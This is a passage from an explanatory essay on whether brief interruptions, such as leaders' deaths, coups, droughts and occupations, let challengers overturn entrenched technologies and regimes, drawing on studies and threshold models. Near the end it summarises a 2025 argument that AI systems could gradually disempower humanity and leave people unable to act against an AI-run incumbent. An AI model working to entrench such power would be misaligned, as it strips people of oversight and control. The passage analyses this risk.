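Only the crisis resembles an interruption. The others make the alternative more attractive or give it somewhere to grow. A niche is especially useful when a technology needs many users to become competitive. For example, a delivery company with its own depot can run electric vans before public chargers exist.

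Some countries have since largely escaped their lock-in to petrol cars by switching to electric ones. Norway began exempting electric cars from taxes in 1990, batteries later became far cheaper, and about nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were fully electric. The lock-in eroded over more than 30 years, with a good deal of government help, while petrol stations stayed open. An interruption might have sped up the change, but if petrol had run short for two weeks in 1996, there would have been almost no electric cars for people to buy.

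### Ten minutes in Sweden

Sweden used an interruption deliberately. Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided to switch anyway in 1963, and a government commission spent the next four years preparing.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. At 4:50 a.m., every vehicle still on the road had to stop, move carefully to the right-hand side and wait until 5:00. The authorities had banned most private traffic for several hours around the change, and workers had prepared some 360,000 road signs. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more cautiously, but later returned to their earlier level.

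Sweden's switch to driving on the right resembled Arthur's island example, except that a government coordinated the drivers. The ban cleared the roads, and the commission told everyone to change sides at the same minute. By the time normal traffic resumed, keeping right was the safe choice, even for people who had voted against the change.

The ten-minute interruption was enough only because four years of preparation came before it. The state that enforced the old rule had also chosen to replace it. A motorists' club that wanted to drive on the right could not have made the same change during a ten-minute break in police enforcement.

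### What separates return from lasting change

The length of an interruption explains little about what changes afterwards. A two-day interruption changed some commuters' routes and one fire changed a business district, while months of heavy bombing left Japan's cities in much the same order of size. It matters more whether the interruption removes people's reasons to return. Hiroshima still had its river and harbour after the bombing, and Boston's landowners kept their titles after the fire. In Britain, by contrast, the institutions that had supported Roman towns disappeared along with the towns.

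Reopening a locked-in outcome also depends on how many people have to change at once. A commuter needs only a chance to try another route, but property owners and drivers depend on what others do. They need something to coordinate their decisions, such as a fire that clears many plots at once or a government that sets the exact time of the switch. There also has to be a replacement available, or time for one to develop. London had other stations, and Frankfurt had decades to grow into a replacement.

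These are only a handful of cases, and economists tend to study interruptions that left good records. A larger limitation is that almost nobody in these cases was fighting to restore the old arrangement. The Underground's managers wanted their stations open again but had no stake in which station a commuter used. No Roman governor returned to close the new British ports, and Berlin could not order airlines out of Frankfurt. By contrast, a ruler who loses the capital for two days can send soldiers to retake it and punish those who changed sides. Boston's landowners come closest to such an incumbent, and they mostly kept the streets as they were.

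## What happened when entrenched political regimes were interrupted?

When a regime falls, the people who run it can lose their income, their freedom or their lives, so they also act during an interruption. Political scientists count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same basic rules, whoever leads it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), whose data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, give three examples of what can happen when a leader goes. Islamic extremists killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, hoping to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. After protests drove out Tunisia's Zine Ben Ali in 2011, members of the old elite helped move the country towards democracy. Similar protests brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979, but clerics then set up a different autocracy.

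Egypt's outcome was the most common. Removing an autocratic leader often does not interrupt the regime. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

### Dictators who died in office

Islam Karimov, who had ruled Uzbekistan since its independence in 1991, died on 2 September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but within a week the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, was interim president. Two months later, the political system was intact.

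Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that this is typical. They examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016):

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
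| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The 87 per cent figure is based on only 79 deaths, so it has an uncertainty range of roughly 78 to 93 per cent, assuming the deaths are independent. About ten regimes ended within a year of the death, and about three of those gave way to democracy.

The two political scientists attribute this to the interests of the people a leader leaves behind. The people around Karimov had supported him for 25 years rather than try to remove him, and his death did not change what they stood to lose. Each did better by agreeing quickly on a successor, even one they disliked, than by starting a fight that could bring down the system. This held even in highly personal dictatorships, which had no strong party or army to manage the succession. These collapsed after 22 per cent of leaders' deaths, compared with 6 per cent for more institutionalised dictatorships.

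The right-hand column of the table is not a neutral baseline, however, because the other exits include coups and revolts. These tend to happen when a regime is already in trouble, and a revolt often removes the leader and the regime together. The table shows that a leader's death disrupts a regime much less than a revolt does, but not how the same regimes would have done if their leaders had lived.

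### Assassination attempts that failed

An ideal test would compare countries whose leader died with otherwise identical countries whose leader lived. Assassination attempts come close to this test because their success often depends on luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking.

Jones and Olken, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They concentrated on attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and compared what followed when the leader died and when the leader survived. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still visible ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on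 institutions.

The 13-point effect is based on few events. Some of the 59 leaders who died were democrats. If 40 were autocrats, for example, the effect would amount to about five countries, so one or two unusual cases could change it noticeably.

Because the study compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, part of the difference it finds may come from the effects of the failures. A dictator who survives an attack has a reason, and an excuse, to arrest opponents. After a bomb wounded Hitler in July 1944, his regime executed thousands of people. Since about four in five attempts in the data failed, the study does not show that attempting an assassination makes democracy more likely.

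### Why both findings can hold

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report how often regimes survive a leader's death in office, and conclude that such a death doesn't create an opening. Jones and Olken report how much a death changes the odds of democracy, and find that it can create one.

A leader's death can make political change much more likely even if change usually doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assassins kill 100 autocrats and narrowly miss another 100. If 16 countries in the first group become democracies and 3 in the second, the killings have raised the chance of democracy by 13 percentage points, but 84 of the 100 countries whose autocrats were killed have not become democracies. Similarly, if a regime with an ailing but living leader has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a given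 year, the 13 per cent that ended within a year of a leader's natural death would be a large increase, even though most regimes survived.

Natural deaths also differ from assassinations. Rumours that Karimov was gravely ill spread several weeks before he died, which gave insiders time to bargain, whereas an assassination gives them no such time. Regimes whose leaders died naturally had already proved durable, since those leaders had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways. An assassination attempt means that at least one opponent is willing to take an enormous risk, and there may be others.

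A leader's sudden death therefore probably opens a small window for change, but the first person to take advantage of it is usually one of the leader's colleagues.

### Long rule and planned succession

The longer a dictator has ruled, the less likely democracy is to follow. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) used data on 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, that held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. A year after the departure, for any reason, of leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, the same regime was in power in 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent. Among leaders who had ruled for less than 20 years, democracy followed in 48 per cent of cases.

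The share was 20 per cent for long-ruling leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands, and 8 per cent for those who were also at least 65. This last group must be small, since the whole dataset contains 181 leaders. The results were much the same five years after the leader left.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer two explanations. The first is that leaders who last 20 years are unusually skilled politicians. The second is that they spend those years weakening courts, parties, competent officials and anyone else who could limit their power. If the second is right, a political lead grows over time, as a technology's lead does under increasing returns, and the same interruption achieves less in a regime's twentieth year than in its fifth. If only the first is right, long rule is a sign of strength but does not add to it. The data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

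Some change happens without a change of regime. Repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader leaves, and most after long personal rule. For a political prisoner, this may matter more than who is president. The easing may partly be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long personal rule.

Most autocrats avoid naming a successor, because the successor could become a rival. Those who do prepare one can make the gap even smaller. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that a personalist dictator helps build a base of supporters for the successor from outside the dictator's inner circle. The successor governs with their help while pushing aside the old inner circle, and later turns on some of these supporters too. On this account, the months after the leader's death are dangerous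 mainly for other members of the elite.

A planned succession can go wrong for the leader who arranged it and still preserve the regime, as happened in Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019 after 29 years, handed the post to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and kept much of his influence as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, a rise in fuel prices set off mass protests. Tokayev used the opening they created to force Nazarbayev out of the council and arrest his allies.

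### Drought in sub-Saharan Africa

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that a recession can bring democracy because the poor temporarily have less to lose by rebelling. The theory is hard to test with ordinary recessions, since a regime's failure can cause a recession as well as result from one. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, avoided this problem by using rainfall data from sub-Saharan Africa. Governments do not control the rain, and a dry year there reduces incomes because so many people farm.

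They compared each country with itself in wetter and drier years, and found that democratic institutions improved significantly after unusually low rainfall. They also used rainfall to isolate temporary changes in income. A temporary fall in income of 1 per cent raised a country's democracy score by 0.9 percentage points and the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a drought that cuts income by 5 per cent raises the probability of a transition by 6.5 percentage points.

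This is the most direct test of a democratic window of opportunity. A drought is a temporary shock from outside politics, so a lasting economic decline cannot explain the result. The result supports the idea that a short period of weakness can change institutions. A drought does not fully interrupt a regime, though, because the police and the army keep working. People have less to lose by resisting, and the ruler may have less money to pay supporters but can still respond.

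The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. The method assumes that rainfall affects politics only through income, but a drought can also drive people into cities or cause anger over how officials distribute food. The estimate comes from one region where farming matters a great deal, and where many governments held their first competitive elections in the early 1990s, after the Cold War. A dry year would hardly reduce incomes in an industrial economy. Even if the average effect was an improvement, the recession may have helped someone stage a coup in some countries.

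### French rule in Germany

Foreign occupation lasts longer than a drought and removes the incumbent directly. French armies occupied the German lands west of the Rhine in the 1790s, and France governed them until 1814. French officials abolished the privileges of nobles and guilds and introduced equality before the law. Other parts of Germany reformed later or under less pressure.

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, asked whether these changes made the occupied areas richer in the long run. They compared 19 German territories, using the growth of towns as a measure of prosperity. The occupied areas appear to have urbanised faster, especially after 1850. In the 2009 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the invasion destroyed the power of elites who would have blocked economic change, leaving these areas better prepared when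 industry arrived decades later.

If this is right, a window can have most of its effect long after it closes. The French only needed to take power from the people who would have obstructed factories in the Rhineland and keep them from regaining it, rather than build the factories themselves.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that Acemoglu and colleagues misdated the four reforms in their model, and that correcting the dates removes all of its explanatory power. They also consider the model's key variable, the number of years since reform, flawed even with the right dates. This criticism is serious because, with only 19 territories, a few dates can decide the result. The effect on growth is best treated as unproven.

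It is easier to establish where the French laws survived. Prussia took over the Rhineland in 1815 but left the French civil code in force, and the code lasted until 1900. In Hesse-Kassel, which Napoleon had made part of a kingdom for his brother, the old ruler returned in 1813 after seven years and abolished the French laws. The reforms may have lasted in the Rhineland because it had been under French rule for about 20 years, so more people had bought land, signed contracts and trained as lawyers under the new rules. They may instead have lasted because the archbishops who had governed much of the region never returned to power.

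The study concerns economic and legal privileges. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that the effect on political institutions and democracy is beyond its scope. The Rhineland went from one monarchy to another, and its people did not choose their government at any point.

### Regime change by foreign powers

Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreign powers set out to change who ruled a country. Democratic reforms such as sponsored elections were not enough to produce democracy. Interveners had little success unless the country was already economically developed and socially homogeneous and had some experience of representative government.

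West Germany and Japan, the usual examples of success, started with advantages. Both were industrial countries with educated populations, and both had held competitive elections before dictatorships or military governments took over. The Allies removed the old leadership, but they did not have to create parties, newspapers and a civil service from nothing. Many of the people who ran the new democracies had been active in politics before the war.

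A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that weak or poor states are the easiest to topple and the least likely to become democracies afterwards. An intervener can therefore interrupt a regime most easily where challengers are least able to use the interruption.

Foreign powers did not choose their targets at random in the 70 cases. They may have chosen many countries where democracy had poor prospects with or without intervention, so a low overall success rate does not show that intervention prevents democracy. The successes do not show that intervention causes democracy either, because Germany might have returned to elections without a long occupation once its dictatorship had collapsed.

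Disorder often follows the removal of an old regime. Downes (2023) compiled cases from the past two centuries in *Catastrophic Success* and found that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. In an earlier essay, which appears as Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, he reported that more than 40 per cent of the affected states had a civil war within ten years. Fighting can begin while the new rulers are still suppressing the remnants of the old regime. After Romanian troops drove out Hungary's communist government in 1919, its successor, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people.

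### Days and decades

The length of an interruption does not reliably predict whether it will work. The United States overthrew the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2001 and supported a new government for 20 years. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left. The new government had lasted as long as French rule in the Rhineland, but it still depended on foreign money and soldiers. The Taliban had also survived, partly by using bases in Pakistan. In terms of the three conditions for a usable window, the occupation kept the incumbent out of government but did not make the change self-sustaining.

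Hungary had a much shorter interruption in 1956. An uprising began on 23 October, and within days a new government had promised multiparty elections. Hungarians broke the local party's control within twelve days, but the regime ultimately depended on Moscow, and Soviet power there had not been interrupted. Soviet tanks began crushing the uprising on 4 November, and communist rule lasted another 33 years.

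Tunisia's opening in 2011 was also brief. The country had trade unions, lawyers' associations and officials who could organise elections, and by the end of the year it had an elected assembly. Ten years later, President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. A change can survive the immediate attempt to restore the old regime and still fail later for other reasons, so a follow-up of one or five years can overstate success.

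The cases suggest that a brief interruption can be enough when organised challengers already exist and the old ruling group is divided or absent. Where those conditions are missing, a long occupation can partly make up for them by keeping the old rulers away while new institutions develop. But even twenty years of occupation will not help if those institutions depend on the occupier to survive. No study here compares short and long interruptions of otherwise similar regimes, so this is an interpretation of the cases, not a measured effect.

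### What the samples leave out

Selection bias limits nearly all of this evidence. Fragile regimes tend to collapse early, so leaders who die in office after decades have mostly led the sturdier ones. Foreign powers choose which regimes to invade, and revolts occur where people think they can win. Only the rainfall study and the assassination study rely on plausibly random variation, and each covers a narrow kind of event.

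There are also fewer independent tests than cases. Ben Ali's fall encouraged the protesters who brought down Mubarak a few weeks later, so the two events are not independent. Several of the studies also share data. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz built their 2022 analysis on the dataset from Geddes and colleagues, so their findings agree partly because they classify the same regimes in the same way.

Windows that nobody used are also missing from most of this evidence. For example, a dictator may lie unconscious for three days while a few colleagues hide it and no potential challenger acts.

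### Regimes with rivals abroad

Every regime in these studies had other states around it, and those states affected how interruptions ended. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz limited their 2022 study to the years after the Cold War because they believe autocracies behaved differently while it lasted. If a change in relations between foreign powers can alter how dictatorships end, removing foreign powers altogether could have a much larger effect.

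If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign army could invade it and exiles would have nowhere to organise. Its subjects could not look across a border and see people living better under different rules. The evidence from occupied Germany and the 70 foreign-imposed changes would not apply. Leaders could still die, incomes could fall and the ruling group could split. Of these, a leader's natural death has been especially unlikely to change the regime.

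Other states can also help an incumbent stay in power. Moscow restored communist rule in Hungary in 1956, and Russian-led troops arrived to support President Tokayev during Kazakhstan's protests in 2022. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power when his father died in 2000, survived years of civil war with help from Russia and Iran. In late 2024, when Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine and Iran's allies were weakened, a rebel offensive brought down his government in less than two weeks. A world government would have no patron to rescue it, and it might find it harder to keep its elite united without a foreign enemy.

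The closest historical comparison may be Tokugawa Japan, whose shoguns governed from 1603 and strictly limited foreign contact from the 1630s. The regime survived the deaths of several shoguns in office and severe famines. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate fell within 15 years. Domestic opponents, some with modern weapons bought from abroad, overthrew it after foreign pressure had exposed its weakness. This is a single case, and the shogunate also had financial troubles, but it fits the worry that deaths and bad harvests alone seldom end a well-organised regime.

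## Who can act while the old arrangement is down?

The Tokugawa shogunate was overthrown mainly by two regional domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, which already had their own officials, treasuries and soldiers when the American warships arrived. Most challengers start with much less, and an interruption is usually too short to build an organisation from nothing, so what they can do during one depends largely on the organisation and resources they already have.

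### The possible challengers

Insiders can act fastest. They hold offices, know which officials to call, and often learn of the interruption before anyone else. They mainly need enough trust in one another to agree on a plan. But they also benefit from the arrangement, so most of them try to take it over, as Mirziyoyev did in Uzbekistan. One exception was Adolfo Suárez in Spain. The dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and the following July the king appointed Suárez, a former head of Franco's political movement, as prime minister. Within five months, Suárez had persuaded Franco's parliament to vote for free elections to a new parliament that would replace it.

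The armed forces can decide the outcome in hours, by seizing the capital or refusing to defend it. In April 1974, junior officers took one day to overthrow a dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for more than forty years, and the country elected an assembly a year later. An officer who wants to act needs units that will obey and some assurance that other units won't fire on them. Without that assurance, most officers wait to see who is winning. Those who do act may keep the power they take.

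An organised opposition, such as a party or a trade union, can call strikes, put up candidates and form a government. It needs members, money and trusted leaders, which take years to acquire, and during those years the incumbent arrests its members and tries to divide them. Poland's Solidarity union signed up millions of members in 1980 and 1981, survived underground after the government banned it, and won 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate in June 1989. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) points out in *Regime change* that even an armed underground group depends on the people around it for supplies, hiding places, information and recruits.

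The wider public can stop work and fill the streets in numbers too large for the police to arrest. People can start without an organisation, but they need a reason to believe others will join them. A crowd cannot draft an electoral law or negotiate with generals, so somebody else usually has to complete the change it starts.

Outside states can offer money, troops and diplomatic recognition. They can act quickly only if they have forces nearby or existing contacts with the challengers. The risk of war often holds them back, and many prefer a government they already know.

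Historians disagree about which of these groups mattered most when communist rule ended in Eastern Europe in 1989. Kotkin and Gross's *Uncivil Society*, which covers East Germany, Poland and Romania, attributes the collapse less to dissidents than to the bankruptcy of the ruling establishment, and compares it to a bank run. This explanation seems more persuasive for Romania, which had almost no organised opposition, than for Poland, where Solidarity was ready to take office.

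### Hidden discontent

In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Sixteen months later, the Shah fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why revolutions like this surprise even the people who lead them. People who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition becomes safer and more rewarding as it grows, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which they would switch.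 Those who hate the regime most have the lowest thresholds. Nobody joins in order to change the government, because one person's support has almost no effect on whether it changes.

The same public calm can therefore hide very different situations. In one of Kuran's examples, nothing changes unless people expect more than half the population to back the opposition. In another, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, and everyone joins it once people expect just over 20 per cent to do so. Public support for the opposition starts at zero in both. In the terms used for the payment apps, the regime's basin of attraction has shrunk in the second example, but nobody can see that from outside.

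Small differences between people can also decide the outcome. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the person who would have joined after one rioter instead waits for two, only the first person riots.

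An interruption can change a threshold in the same way. Suppose that ten journalists at a state television station would all like to stop reading out the government's bulletins. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must refuse first. Here are four versions of the group:

| Thresholds of the ten journalists | How many refuse |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 10 |
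| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the first row, nobody will refuse first, so the bulletins continue. Then the president falls ill, and the censor who sits beside one of the journalists stays at home. That journalist's threshold drops from one to zero, and she refuses. Her refusal is enough for the colleague whose threshold is one to refuse too, then the colleague whose threshold is two, and so on until all ten have refused.

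In the third row, one journalist has a threshold of four instead of three, so the refusals stop at three people, whom the station can easily dismiss. The fourth group is the most willing to refuse on average, but nobody in it will refuse first.

An interruption can set off a large change without altering what anyone privately wants. Sometimes people only need to believe that others are about to act, and a rumour can be enough to persuade them. Kuran describes leaders as people with an unusual ability to detect and expose the regime's weakness. The incumbent can try to stop the process by showing early that it still punishes people. The winners of a revolution remember how quickly the last government lost its support, and Kuran thinks this is a major reason they go on to repress people who fought beside them.

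The theory also explains why misery alone doesn't cause revolts. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly's study of France between 1830 and 1960, which found no correlation between collective violence and discontent. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, and after a revolution many people have reason to claim they always opposed the old regime.

Simulations can at least test whether the mechanism would work, and under what conditions. In Rubin's (2011) simulations, centralised authority reduced social and institutional change when people's networks had a short range, but increased it when the range was greater. If the same is true outside simulations, a highly centralised regime has good reason to cut off telephone service before taking other measures, because telephones extend the range of people's networks.

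### Committed minorities in the laboratory

A few people can also change a group's behaviour by refusing to give way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who stuck to a different name.

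In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population, only 6 per cent of the other participants, on average, were using the new name by the last round. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, so the tipping point for this game lay between 21 and 25 per cent.

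The change is so sharp because of how people learn from recent experience. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, players remember about their last 12 rounds and choose the name that would have matched the most partners. Suppose that 15 per cent of a player's partners are confederates and everyone else still uses the old name. The chance that at least seven of the last 12 partners were confederates, enough to make the player switch, is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely.

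A minority large enough to change a convention still needs time to do it. The 2024 paper *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* simulates a similar game and reports that a minority above the threshold fails if the game ends too soon, while a larger minority succeeds faster. Challengers with only a few days would therefore need more committed people than challengers with a year.

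Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal figure. Headlines from the lead author's university still presented it as the tipping point for large-scale social change, which *Social tipping points are probably overrated* criticises. Published estimates of the critical share range from 3.5 to 40 per cent, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), though they come from very different settings.

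The share varies even more among language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with four models released in 2023 and 2024, in groups of 24 or 48 copies of the same model. Each copy saw a record of its last few rounds and gained points when its choice matched its partner's. Once a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added copies that always chose the other.

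The committed minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one copy out of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. In one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority. The copies had often shown no preference between the letters when tested alone, so those tests could not have predicted a group's resistance to change.

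Critics suggested that the models might just be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that further results are coming but more work is needed. Ashery and colleagues do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. They used random pairs and arbitrary letters, and they warn that realistic networks and more sensitive norms could change the results.

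Both games differ greatly from politics. Nobody's income or safety depended on keeping the old name, and no player could jail another. The confederates risked nothing by being different, whereas a dissident may lose a job or be killed. Incumbents can also use committed minorities of their own. Centola and colleagues mention research on how the Chinese government pays people to steer discussions on social media. The experiments show that a stubborn minority can overturn a convention held in place only by habit and coordination, but they are weak evidence of how many people it takes to bring down a government.

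### Plans made in advance

A challenger who gains power for two weeks has little time to decide how to use it. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in the American federal government. He describes three separate streams: problems come to officials' attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood or the people in office change. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change creates a chance for action, and advocates then try to join all three streams before it closes. They usually have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

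The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

The financial crisis of 2008 offers evidence on both sides. In 2007, the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed an American agency to protect people from unsafe loans, and Congress created one in 2010. But Congress did not adopt a proposal that economists had been making since the 1930s, to stop banks from lending out their customers' deposits. That proposal would have cost the banks far more and had few powerful supporters.

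Chile is an example of a plan that existed before it had a sponsor. Before the military coup of September 1973, a group of economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, had written a long programme of free-market reforms. The new rulers had copies almost immediately but did not fully adopt the programme until 1975, after high inflation had persisted. The programme influenced the generals' policies, but it did not bring them to power or make them want the reforms.

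Plans are easy to overvalue because somebody has one for almost everything. After any crisis, one can find a document that anticipated the outcome and forget the hundreds that did not. A fair test would also count the plans that went nowhere, and Kingdon's theory doesn't predict which ones those will be. Still, a plan saves time and gives people who have never met something to agree on. In a short interruption, that agreement may matter more than having the best plan available.

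### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was about to sign a treaty that would give the country's republics much of the central government's power. On 18 August, two days before the ceremony, a group of senior officials confined him to his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning, they sent tanks into Moscow and announced that an emergency committee had taken over. Its members included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed unit in the country.

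They had prepared badly and failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who reached the Russian parliament building that morning. He climbed onto a tank outside it and declared the committee illegal. He then issued decrees claiming authority over Soviet institutions on Russian territory. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. The commanders of an elite KGB unit balked at storming it, and on 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow. Gorbachev returned that night, but few people still obeyed his government.

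Leaders of the Soviet republics used the confusion at once. Estonia's parliament declared full independence on 20 August, while the coup was still under way, and Latvia's followed on 21 August. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August with the votes of its communist majority, many of whom feared Yeltsin's moves against the Party in Moscow. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters confirmed the decision in December, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that month.

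The leaders who acted fastest had spent years preparing. Russians had elected Yeltsin two months before the coup with 57 per cent of the vote, so he had a staff, a building and a better claim to authority than the committee. In the Baltic republics, independence movements had won elections in 1990 and already ran the governments. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990. Russia and the Baltic republics therefore already had leaders and demands when the coup began.

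Others were much less ready. Few workers answered Yeltsin's call for a general strike, and the crowd outside the parliament was perhaps 1 per cent of Moscow's nine million people. The crowd mattered because it stood where the troops would have had to attack. Kuran's model allows for this by giving some people more weight than others. Foreign governments mostly reacted to events. On 1 August, US President George H. W. Bush had warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism", and the United States did not recognise the Baltic states until 2 September.

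Yeltsin had no agreed economic plan. A programme for moving to a market economy in 500 days had existed for a year, but Gorbachev had backed away from it in the autumn of 1990. Yeltsin's advisers wrote another after the coup, and the government did not free most prices until January 1992.

In Central Asia, the old rulers were the ones ready to act when the coup in Moscow failed in August 1991. Islam Karimov had led Uzbekistan's Communist Party since 1989, and he stayed in power after the republic's parliament declared independence on 31 August. The failed coup opened the way for elected governments in the Baltic republics, but in Uzbekistan it led to a longer dictatorship.

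Soviet central authority had been weakening for years before the coup, so the coup alone does not explain any of this. The Communist Party had given up its legal monopoly on power in March 1990. Elections that year had given the republics parliaments that claimed their own right to rule, and some republics were withholding taxes from Moscow. In January 1991, Soviet troops had killed 14 people in Vilnius without bringing down Lithuania's government, and officers had seen politicians avoid the blame. The coup plotters were trying to restore the old order and thought they were running out of time.

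By the time of the three-day Soviet coup in 1991, the regime's erosion had already produced challengers who held office and had voters behind them. The coup let them finish in days what might otherwise have taken years of negotiation. A similar coup in 1981 would probably have changed only the top leaders. The 1991 coup is the clearest case of a short window working, but it happened in a regime that already had such challengers.

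### When nobody is left who can act

Challengers can lose the ability to act long before an interruption comes. Libya and Tunisia both lost their dictators in 2011, but Libya had no independent organisations to match Tunisia's trade unions. Muammar Gaddafi had banned political parties for decades and kept most state institutions weak. Libyans elected a congress in 2012, but armed groups held much of the real power, and a new civil war began in 2014. Libya had also just fought a war involving foreign air forces, so the lack of independent organisations explains only part of the difference.

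An incumbent can win by waiting for its opposition to shrink. Suppose an opposition has 1,000 experienced organisers, loses 5 per cent of them each year to age, exile and prison, and cannot train replacements. It will have about 360 left after 20 years and about 77 after 50. If the opposition needs 200 organisers to use a window, any interruption after the thirty-second year comes too late, however badly it disables the incumbent.

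*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most of humanity could lose influence without anyone planning it. It argues that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems take over more of these roles, governments and companies have less need to keep people satisfied, and people lose influence gradually, in steps that don't have to look like a seizure of power.

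If that happened, several of the challengers above would lose their main source of strength. A general strike matters only if the work stops, and the commanders who balked in Moscow mattered because the committee had nobody else to send. People might also lose the skills to run a ministry or a power grid themselves, which would matter most if the incumbent were an institution run by AI. An outage that disabled the incumbent's systems could then also disable the systems that challengers needed to communicate and distribute food.

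The argument is a forecast, and the process could be slower or less complete than Kulveit and colleagues fear. AI could also help challengers, for example by drafting laws or organising volunteers in hours instead of months. But during an interruption, this would help only if the systems still worked and took instructions from the challengers. People who wanted to be sure they could act without AI would have to practise beforehand, while the old arrangement was still running and practice seemed unnecessary.

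## Could the opening make things worse?

An interruption helps whoever is ready to use it, including people with terrible aims. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge overthrew a failing military government in Cambodia. Within four years they had murdered about a quarter of the population, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

An opening can go wrong in three ways. The new arrangement can be as bad as the old one or worse, as in Cambodia. The old arrangement can return, as in Hesse-Kassel in 1813. Or nobody manages to establish a new arrangement, and people live with years of disorder, as in Libya after 2014.

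### What usually follows an autocracy

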